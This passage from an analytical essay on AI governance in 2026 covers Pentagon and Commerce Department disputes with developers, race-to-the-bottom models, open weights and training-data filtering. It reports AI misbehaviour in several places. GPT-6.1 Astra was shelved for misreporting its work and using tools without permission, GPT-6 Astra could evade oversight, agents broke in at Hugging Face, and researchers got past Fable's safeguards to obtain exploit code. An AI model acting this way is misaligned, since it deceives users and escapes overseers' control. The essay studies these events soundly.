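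A month later the federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The 2–1 ruling concerned a separate designation under a 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but read the law as covering "any person" who may manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic had no remote off switch, but this did not help its case, because it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of the company's opinions.

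Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the other verbs in the definition, such as "sabotage", showed that "manipulate" meant something deceptive, whereas Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings conflict less on the law than they seem to. The majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The judges disagreed about the government's motive and which copies of Claude mattered. Lin considered the copies already on military computers, which Anthropic can't touch, while the majority considered the next version. The Pentagon would depend on Anthropic for that version, much as users of Chinese open-weight models depend on Chinese developers for the next release.

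The majority was right that this dependence exists. But every AI developer shapes its models through training, so the same reasoning could apply to any supplier that insists on a limit. Anthropic made a similar argument on 13 October, when it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic objected in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

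The request to the full court was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it acts, the designation under the 2018 law stands and keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems. Lin's ruling went against the wider bans, which covered federal agencies and contractors' unrelated business.

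### Who should set the limits

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president and Congress can outlaw a weapon, whereas Amodei was not elected. If every supplier added its own conditions, the armed forces would be working under many different sets of private rules. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier that the military relies on keeping control over lawful military uses.

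Two incidents made this a practical concern for the Pentagon. Michael said Anthropic had offered to allow exceptions to its limits if officials called the company for permission when they needed one, which seems impractical in the middle of a battle. An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael took the question as a sign that the company might disable its software. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that he did not object to that use of Claude.

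Anthropic's best argument is that "all lawful uses" lets the government judge its own limits. Government lawyers are the first to decide what the law allows, often in secret, and Congress may take years to deal with a new kind of surveillance. The developer also knows more than the buyer about where its model fails. If officials can ruin any supplier that refuses, they will eventually have only suppliers that agree to everything, which would help a leader who wanted to use AI to seize power.

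These arguments are partly compatible. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose whichever supplier it liked, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers that had never raised the same concerns. But as the Yale law blog Notice & Comment points out, the Pentagon invoked a rarely used security law instead of ending the relationship through ordinary procurement. The democratic argument justifies changing suppliers but not punishing the old one, which also pressures every other company.

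Anthropic's refusal was still fairly weak protection. The company had already given up most of its restrictions, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. When one developer refuses, the state loses access to one model, which matters only if that model is clearly better than the alternatives. Congress could write both limits into law so that neither a chief executive nor a secretary could drop them alone.

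### The June 2026 limits on new models

The Pentagon had acted mainly as a customer. In June other officials began to decide who else could be one.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations doing defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later the company received an order from the Commerce Department. Anthropic described its contents in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent it (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

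The order required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the model had then identified software flaws and, in one case, written code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in downplaying the problem, but if its tests were sound, the order could not keep this ability from anyone, since people could get it from a Chinese company.

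On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new safeguard that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. Access returned on 1 July under what Bove (2026) called a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

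The government asked OpenAI to limit its release of GPT‑5.6 Sol but did not order it to. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June, says the request was to start with a small group of partners whose names OpenAI had shared with officials. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that customers needed government clearance, with OpenAI submitting names and officials giving feedback. Around 20 organisations were approved, according to the newsletter article *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary and said such a process should not become the long-term default. But the same administration had just forced Anthropic to take its best models offline, so refusing would have looked risky.

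Gatekeeping of this kind gives the government time to examine a model. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that the administration wanted intelligence agencies to find possible threats before criminals and hostile governments could use GPT-5.6. If a new model could break into many important systems, a few weeks' delay might matter a great deal. A company that loses money every day it waits shouldn't be the only judge of whether its product is ready. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it follows a fair and transparent process set out in law.

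It also lets officials decide which businesses get the best tools. They could favour friendly companies or punish critics, and Roytburg and Nolan report a warning that a company denied access would have no legal recourse. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government had published neither the June order nor its reasons. Some people therefore suspected that the government had singled out Anthropic because of its quarrel with the Pentagon, and the Commerce Department could have ended the speculation by explaining the threat.

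The legal basis was doubtful too. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the department had concluded in three advisory opinions that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill that would let the department regulate such use. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

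Limits on release do not take a model away from its developer either. Under the June order, Anthropic's American staff could still use both models while its customers waited.

### Refusal and inspection

A closed developer can check the state's power only while it is able to refuse government demands, and the state must be able to see what happens inside the company to check the developer. Legal rights alone are not enough to secure either ability.

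A company can refuse the state's demands only if it has income that the state can't easily cut off. Anthropic told the court in California that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with concerns about the dispute. A company that depended on military contracts could hardly have taken that risk. The state must also still need something from the company. Once the Pentagon has a copy of Claude on its own systems, Anthropic can withhold only later versions.

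Seeing inside a model is harder than testing it. Before the military uses a new Claude model, the Pentagon and cloud companies give it prompts and compare its answers with those of other models and people. Such tests can miss a hidden aim, as questions alone did in the audit by Marks and colleagues. Michael's fear of hidden biases was therefore reasonable in general, though he had no evidence of any in Claude. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the appeal hearing. But excluding one supplier still leaves the military with other models it can't see inside, so this is a reason to inspect every supplier's models more deeply.

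After the June dispute, Anthropic offered the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, along with technical staff and computing power for the tests. This should make it harder for the company to hide a dangerous ability. It may also make the company less willing to refuse other requests, because officials could threaten to delay its next product. The Commerce Department tests the models and the Pentagon wants to use them, but both answer to the president. Inspectors would be harder to use in this way if they reported to Congress, and if they published their findings, the public wouldn't have to rely on the government's account.

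### If the state owned the developer

If the US government took over the leading AI companies and ran them as one military project, private executives would lose their power over the most capable AI, the state could protect the model weights with its best security, and Congress would vote on the budget. In these respects the project might be more accountable than the companies are now.

But in a national project, the dispute of February 2026 would have gone very differently. Hegseth would have told a subordinate to remove the two limits. The project would have had no contract to decline, and a government laboratory can't sue its own department for violating its free speech. Lin's ruling also relied partly on Pentagon documents that Anthropic saw only after it sued. Her court also heard from 38 employees of major AI companies, who said the measures threatened to silence professional debate,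 but in a national project people like them would be working for the government they were criticising.

If the government ran the project, it would own all of it and could inspect all of it. But the inspectors and the engineers would have the same superior, who could classify whatever the inspectors found. Some checks would remain, such as officers who refuse unlawful orders, congressional committees, and employees who leak. All of them work better with independent experts outside the project. Citizens could still sue over illegal surveillance, but only if they found out about it.

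A government can get much of the same control without buying the companies. If every AI contract requires "any lawful use", as Hegseth ordered in January 2026, and companies expect severe punishment for objecting, they can keep their shareholders and their weights and still be unable to refuse. A publicly owned project could have more freedom to refuse. Congress could give the models to a civilian agency with its own legal limits and independent inspectors, and require the armed forces to apply to it for each new use. The agency could turn them down for as long as Congress protected its independence.

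## Competition between developers and the pressure to cut safety

A developer that is free to refuse the government may still feel unable to slow down, because a rival might overtake it. Most businesses compete without endangering anyone. Competition becomes a race when a developer would lose its chance of winning by being cautious. An airline that spends an extra week on maintenance loses only a week's fares, but if a developer spends an extra six months on testing, a rival may by then have built the AI that determines who leads from then on.

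In ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Nick Reese, a former technology official at the US Department of Homeland Security, points out that people judge an airline by whether it is punctual and hasn't crashed, but put up with serious failures in AI. Airlines gain little by skimping on maintenance, since passengers and regulators punish crashes. The pressure a race puts on AI developers to cut safety depends on how much finishing first is worth and how much time they save by skipping precautions.

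### A mathematical model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how these pressures interact. Their race has four steps:

1. Each team has a level of skill, a random number between zero and some ceiling.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.
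4. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values another team's success depends on what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At enmity 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at enmity 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. Take two teams with enmity 1 and a skill ceiling of 1, neither of which knows how skilled either team is. Suppose both start at a safety level of 0.9, so each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.9 to it, so it gains about 0.009. It also loses 0.005, because it adds a 0.01 risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have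 won anyway. The team is better off cutting safety, and so is its rival. Both stop at a safety level of 0.5, where the gain equals the loss. Each team still wins half the time, as it would if both had stayed fully safe, but half of these races now end in disaster.

For any number of teams without information, the equilibrium safety level is the skill ceiling divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. If the skill ceiling equals enmity, five teams would choose a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own victory riskier.

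The formulas give these chances of disaster when the skill ceiling is 1:

| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

"Racing to the Precipice" models a race between AI teams, in which less enmity between the teams always reduces the risk of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the risk is higher when teams have information about skill than when they have none. A team that learns it is weak has to take more risks to compete, and stronger teams then cut their own safety to stay ahead. But secrecy also makes it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

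Adding teams can occasionally reduce the danger. If the skill ceiling is 10, skill matters far more than corner-cutting. If enmity is also 1 and each team knows only its own skill, the chance of disaster is 1.3 per cent with two teams and about 0.5 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five is rarely weak. Armstrong and colleagues still generally recommend encouraging teams to merge and favouring technical approaches in which skimping on safety saves little time.

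### How realistic the assumptions are

The percentages depend on chosen inputs, so they can't be used as forecasts for real companies. The directions of the effects are more useful, though they also depend on assumptions.

Armstrong and colleagues assume in their race model that only the first AI matters. In 2026 several companies sell models of similar strength, and a company that comes second still earns billions. That should make developers less desperate to win. But a losing developer's AI can also cause a disaster, which cannot happen in the race model. The assumption of a single winner would become more realistic if AI took over AI research and a small lead began to grow by itself.

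They also assume that safety always slows a team down. In an online discussion of the paper, *ai arms race*, a reader objected that developers need some safety to make their systems work in the real world. A programming assistant that deletes the wrong files is dangerous and hard to sell. The objection holds for precautions that customers notice within days. It is weaker for months of testing against a failure that may never occur, or for restrictions that make a useful system slower.

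The model also assumes that teams know exactly how much risk they are taking. Real developers have to guess, and those who underestimate the danger will cut safety more than teams do in the model's equilibrium. One optimistic developer could then pressure the others to keep up.

In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts modelled the race to build advanced AI as a series of rounds, in which developers earn money along the way and choose each time whether to take precautions. Developers who skip precautions move faster but risk a setback or being caught. If the finish is close, those who ignore safety tend to win at society's expense, so there is a case for regulation. If the finish is far off, it can be better not to regulate strictly, because strict rules would hold back some risk-taking that brings benefits sooner. Regulators therefore need a rough idea of how near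 the finish is, but AI researchers' estimates differ by decades.

### Lead time and a merged Western project

A leader has more room for caution than the other teams. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when everyone knows everyone's skill, the winner's safety level equals its lead in skill divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. To overtake, the runner-up must accept a safety level below the leader's by more than the size of the lead. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader can set its safety level no higher than 0.3, because above that the runner-up could overtake it and still keep some safety. If enmity falls to 0.5, the runner-up is less averse to losing, and the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6.

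Hadshar and Davidson apply the same idea to countries in their Forethought paper on a single Western project. Merging the American companies would end the race between them, although teams inside the project might still compete for promotion or computing power. Regulation could also slow a race between separate companies, so the benefit of a merger depends on how well the government would otherwise regulate them.

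The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If the merged project pooled all the companies' chips, it might advance faster and extend the American lead. It could then use that lead to pause at the most valuable moment, when AI is about as capable as people but not yet far beyond them. Hadshar and Davidson add that this strategy works best if the winner takes everything, both sides act rationally, and each side judges the gap correctly. A government that wrongly believes it is behind will race even when it has time to spare.

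If the United States merged its AI laboratories, China would respond. Suppose the United States is twelve months ahead and the merger would add four. If China then merged its own laboratories and gained six months, the American lead would shrink to ten, and both countries would reach dangerous AI sooner. China might also try harder to steal the model weights, or blockade Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. The US government would also have trouble pausing a project it had presented to the public as a way to beat China. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, and which capabilities a country would have to lead in for the lead to count. A few months' advantage in software may matter little to a country with weaker factories and less electricity.

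Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger would probably intensify the race with China and would not greatly reduce the danger of AI taking over. They hold this view tentatively, and a merger might instead extend the American lead if, for example, China lacked the chips to speed up.

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth commented that Hadshar and Davidson's post had missed the most important consideration, that centralisation would "massively slow down capabilities progress". Another reader asked whether centralisation had slowed the American nuclear programme. Wentworth replied that hardly anyone in the West had been working on a bomb before the Manhattan Project, so the project started the work rather than merging existing efforts. He preferred the example of fusion power, where many groups learned quickly in the 1960s until one expensive reactor design, the tokamak, took most of the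 money. Others answered that fusion had to wait for better magnets and electronics, and that the difficulty of the problem might have caused the centralisation.

AI in 2026 resembles fusion in the 1960s more than the atomic bomb in 1942, since several well-funded organisations are already trying different approaches. A single project would probably also be less well run than the best of several competing companies. If Wentworth is right that a merger would slow progress, it isn't obvious whether that counts for or against it. Slower progress would give everyone more time to solve safety problems, but it would also reduce the American project's lead. One author replied that he and his co-authors had counted slowness only as a threat to the lead, and accepted that others might welcome it. He still disliked slowing work through bureaucracy, because that delays safety research too.

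The same author later wrote that further conversations had made him more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but he also thought two were probably better than six. That seems a reasonable compromise between fears of racing and of concentrated power, though it depends on a government being able to keep the number at two.

### Competing on safety

Competition can also push developers towards caution. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's original strategy as a "race to the top", in which a company shows that careful development can succeed commercially and others have to match it. Companies have reason to look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and build safer products if customers want them. This last incentive depends on customers being able to tell which products are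 safer, which is often very difficult.

The comments on Hadshar and Davidson's post include a long argument about this difficulty. One commenter said he had seen no race to the top in the previous year. He said companies mostly shared safety research with little direct use in their products, because sharing anything more valuable would help competitors. In his view, they felt pressure to publish a policy on dangerous capabilities, but not to publish a strong one. He doubted that even 500 people could check a technical argument that one company's AI was safer than another's. An author replied that customers could defer to a regulator or a government testing institute instead of checking it themselves.

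On balance, the commenter came to trust consumer pressure somewhat less in 2025, after several companies released models that plainly lied to users and many customers, including him, switched to them anyway because they were more capable. He thought OpenAI's withdrawal of an overly flattering version of GPT-4o might make companies look responsive to that pressure.

A better argument for multiple developers, which doesn't depend on customers, is that one responsible laboratory might find strong experimental evidence that ordinary training produces AI that schemes against its makers, or work out an affordable way to prevent it. Every other developer and regulator would then have a reason to act, and rivals could no longer say that safe development was impossible. Keeping only one laboratory, chosen at random, would make such a discovery less likely. But a solution helps only if the other developers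 adopt it before one of them causes a catastrophe.

A small example of competition on safety came in September 2026, when Amodei called for slower progress and promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that Anthropic's employees have, including offices, badges and laptops. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon said his company would do the same. This measure is well suited to a race to the top because it is easy for outsiders to see and is a small sacrifice compared with delaying a model.

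Companies would find it hard to coordinate a slowdown on their own, because each would lose money and none could easily tell whether the others had really slowed. Amodei therefore wanted governments to help the companies coordinate, and eventually to reach agreements with China, which would require a way to verify a pause. He argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. That is plausible if competitors slow down too, but a company that slows alone may lose its whole lead within months.

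Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous but objects to letting the competing companies police themselves. He notes that Anthropic was ahead at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya went further and read Amodei's essay as a case for stopping open source and concentrating power in Anthropic. A slowdown that applies equally to everyone tends to keep the leader ahead, which gives it a commercial reason to propose one. The proposal might still be right, but someone other than the leader should set its terms.

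### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Two weeks after that essay, OpenAI cancelled a release planned for October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported in The Wall Street Journal on 28 September that researchers had raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra during internal tests. The model could complete harder tasks without human help than its predecessors could. But it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

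OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved a new model. The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said the model had become less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what it was authorised to do and telling users what it had done.

OpenAI held back a nearly finished product that was better than its predecessor in several ways, even though it had close competitors. The company's safety researchers evidently had enough influence to stop the launch. This is evidence against the most pessimistic view of racing, because no team would hold back such a product in the equilibrium for five hostile teams.

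The decision may have done OpenAI fairly little harm, however. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more GPT-6 models the week before. Customers already had something new to use. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026), so the gap in its range lasted only weeks.

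Customers would also notice these faults. A business does not want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. After a summer of widely publicised incidents, including the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face, another failure could have brought lawsuits and new regulation. There were therefore both commercial and safety reasons for the same decision, and an outsider can't tell how much each contributed. A harder test of concern for safety would be a model that customers loved and whose dangers they would never see.

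OpenAI kept developing more capable AI. It planned to work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be stronger than the one it had shelved. Jain said the company also wanted internal development to be safe, but used the phrase "extremely high bar" only for models that it ships to users. If developers are racing to build the most capable AI first, one of them can withhold a product without slowing down. OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra despite warning that it could at times evade human oversight. GPT-6.1 failed partly by comparison with Astra, and a company that measures each version against the last could keep making safer models that are still far from safe.

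### How open weights change the incentive

Publishing a model's weights shortens the leader's lead, because competitors can study the model, fine-tune it, or train their own on its outputs instead of repeating much of the work. Publishing the weights may also bring more developers into the race, though most people who download them could never pay to train a successor. In the race model, both changes are bad for safety because the leader has less time to spend on precautions and more teams are close enough to threaten its lead.

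But publication also reduces the reward for winning. If an open-weight model is likely to match a new closed model within about four months, the winner can charge high prices only for that long. Losing also hurts less, since the losers will soon have a similar model. This works like a fall in enmity. By the formula for the leader's safety, if open release halved both the lead and the enmity, the leader's level of safety would stay the same.

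Open weights can reduce both the prize for winning and the leader's lead. These effects probably don't cancel in practice, and which is larger depends on what the developers want. For a company interested mainly in sales, competition from free models can remove much of the prize. The company may also release new models more often, because it now has to stay ahead continually instead of winning once. A government that wants a few months of military superiority would value those months just as highly if the technology became free afterwards, so open weights would shorten its lead without giving it much reason to slow down.

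Hadshar and Davidson note that if China could easily steal the weights of American models, the United States would have less reason to race for a lead it couldn't keep. But they expect better security to reduce racing overall, because a country that feels secure in its lead can slow down. The same reasoning suggests that publishing frontier models would, on balance, make a race between hostile states worse.

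One proposal is for the government to require the leading developer to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. This would stop the leader from pulling so far ahead that it could dominate everyone, while leaving it some advantage. But it would also limit how long the leader could pause before the others caught up, so a rule designed to prevent concentration of power would leave less time for safety work.

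Open-weight developers also face competitive pressure to release early, because a company that publishes late may find that programmers have already built their tools around another model. A rushed open-weight release is also harder to fix than a closed one, because the developer can't take the model offline and add a safeguard the way Anthropic did with Fable 5.

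## How dangerous capabilities spread through publication, theft and imitation

A dangerous capability can spread beyond its developer in three ways. The developer may publish the model's weights, somebody may steal them, or a competitor may imitate the model by training on its answers. Closed development rules out publication but only makes theft harder. If the company sells access to its model, competitors can still collect the answers they need to imitate it.

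### Why published models lose their safeguards

A closed developer trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, runs separate programs called classifiers that screen requests and answers, and keeps records of each account. Of these protections, only the trained refusals are part of the model's weights. Someone who runs the model on their own computers can remove the classifiers, as Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) note in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*.

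Trained refusals are weak because developers add them late. During pretraining, the longest stage of training, the model learns facts and skills from an enormous body of text. The developer then trains it much more briefly to refuse some requests, which seldom deletes what it knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that describes the result as a "wrapper" around intact capabilities. A little more training can remove the refusals, and even methods designed to withstand this usually fail within a few hundred training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights.

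A developer also can't repair copies people have already downloaded. Moonshot could publish a corrected Kimi K3, but anyone who preferred the faulty version would keep it. Taking the original files off the internet wouldn't help, since nobody knows who has copies.

A developer that publishes weights has to consider what people may be able to do with them in the years after release. Someone could combine a model from 2026 with training data or search tools that appear in 2028, which the developer could not have included in tests before release.

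### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If later training can't reliably remove knowledge, the developer can try to keep the model from ever learning it. O'Brien and colleagues, most of them at the research group EleutherAI or the UK AI Security Institute, tested this by training several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights, and they differed mainly in the text they learned from.

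The researchers had a language model extract key terms from about 24,000 scientific documents on subjects related to biological threats. Their filter flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the total. For another model, a second program checked the documents flagged in the last phase of training and restored those that appeared harmless. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power that training needed.

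O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Models can do well on such tests without any knowledge of biology. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on this one, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and their general knowledge was not reduced.

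The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining. Some of those safeguards also failed when the researchers fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles, as a company might do for innocent reasons. The filtered models did not regain the missing biology knowledge when trained on those articles.

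However, Maiwald and colleagues estimate that an attack using ten thousand steps of fine-tuning would take about ten hours on a single data-centre chip, and that anyone with suitable text could undo the safeguard for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues concede that a person who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands, but they expect the text to be harder to get than the computing power. The dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of real weapons knowledge would probably be harder to assemble than this harmless substitute. Filtering therefore protects best against people who lack expertise, and less well against a state weapons programme, which already employs experts who could write the missing text.

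Even that protection largely disappears when the data left out are public. Maiwald and colleagues studied models that biologists use to predict the effects of mutations, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. Developers usually publish the models' weights, and some leave viruses out of the training data as a precaution. The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion weights, both with and without viral proteins in the training data.

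Filtering the training data worked at first, and it worked better on larger models. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting viral mutations, but almost as much on other proteins. The protection was uneven, because most of the lost ability concerned a single family of viruses, the retroviruses. When the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on the sequences they had left out, the lost ability came back for no more than about $80 of computing time. Restoring it cost more in larger models, which suggests that the safeguard, though very weak so far, may strengthen with scale.

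Developers may be able to make it more expensive for attackers to train a withheld capability back into a model. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of a model's training data and also trained the model, at intervals, to get worse at predicting such text. For a model with 1 billion weights, an attacker then needed more than twenty times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model as they would have needed if the developers had only filtered the data. If the cost also rose twentyfold, a $100 attack would cost $2,000. That would not deter a determined group, but the group might struggle to find twenty times as much specialised text.

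Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that somebody gives it later, however much computing power the defender has. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models the summary of a relevant paper, the models answered questions about it well. One of the other safeguards made models fail at this task, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The researchers point out that anyone able to find the right paper could also read it without a model's help, so the model may add little.

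The other limit is that filtering seems to remove precise knowledge but not general tendencies. Earlier attempts to filter toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to provoke. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can learn to be abusive or compliant from almost any text, whereas a laboratory technique appears in only a few documents. A developer therefore probably can't filter out a willingness to deceive as it can filter out virology.

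Closed developers can also use filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes that they offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users a fully capable one. The developer could make the second model fairly efficiently by adding the missing knowledge to the first, rather than training from scratch. A developer that publishes weights can't separate its users like this, because anyone can download what it publishes.

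### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot applied the idea to a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to K3. The company said it had removed material about cyberattacks before publishing the weights. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had seen the model's hacking ability rise steadily during the later stages of training. It traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security tasks the model practised by trial and reward. Moonshot cut both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

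Moonshot says it cut the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It measured the effect by asking models to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, with three attempts at each task. The published version solved 81 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained without the cuts. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 per cent, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

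The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But they removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, so people can now download a model that is far better at hacking than the one Moonshot published in July. Moonshot deserves some credit for publishing a comparison that most developers, open or closed, have never made.

Hacking is probably harder to filter out than virology. A model can be an excellent programmer without knowing how a virus spreads between mammals, but anyone who understands a large program well enough to repair it already knows much of what an attacker needs. Removing all of that knowledge would ruin the product. Moonshot's two scores also don't show how quickly someone could restore the missing skill by fine-tuning. The data needed to restore hacking skill are fairly easy to find, because security researchers publish a great deal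 about old flaws.

### Marginal risk

Moonshot's defence of the release rests on marginal risk, meaning the harm that a release adds beyond what is already possible. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) quotes the company's principle that it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model, scored 85.7 per cent on the same test. A criminal who can download that model gains little hacking ability from K3.1 Pro.

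Marginal risk is the right measure of what one decision changes. If a textbook in every university library explains a technique, a model that repeats the explanation adds little risk, and withholding the model would give up its benefits for almost no gain in safety. The same reasoning counts against some government restrictions. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a Foreign Policy In Focus article, attributes the reversal of the June order against Anthropic partly to the availability of comparable capabilities elsewhere.

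The answer depends heavily on the comparison, though. Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with closed models that had been public for at least three months. But an equally skilled closed model refuses many requests to attack a system, and its developer can close the account of someone who keeps asking. It is therefore much less useful to a criminal than one would expect from its test score. A fair comparison would measure what criminals could already get models to do, with closed models' safeguards in place and open models' safeguards removed.

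The standard also shifts with every release. OpenAI used it in 2025 when it published the weights of its gpt-oss models after concluding that they were not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls the standard a "moving target". Suppose developers may publish any model that scores no more than five points above the best one available. Ten successive releases could then raise the best available score by fifty points.

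A fixed limit on how capable an open model may be at hacking would stop this drift, but one developer obeying it would prevent very little if others ignored it. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models similar to gpt-oss within weeks, without presenting comparable tests. Developers can therefore justify each release by its low marginal risk, even when they would have been wiser to agree on a limit together.

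### The unilateralist's curse

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg use the term "unilateralist's curse" for a problem that arises when several people can each take an irreversible step alone. Suppose each of them wants to do good but estimates the consequences with some error. If the step is harmful, most will decide against it, but it happens as soon as one of them makes a large enough mistake, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic person.

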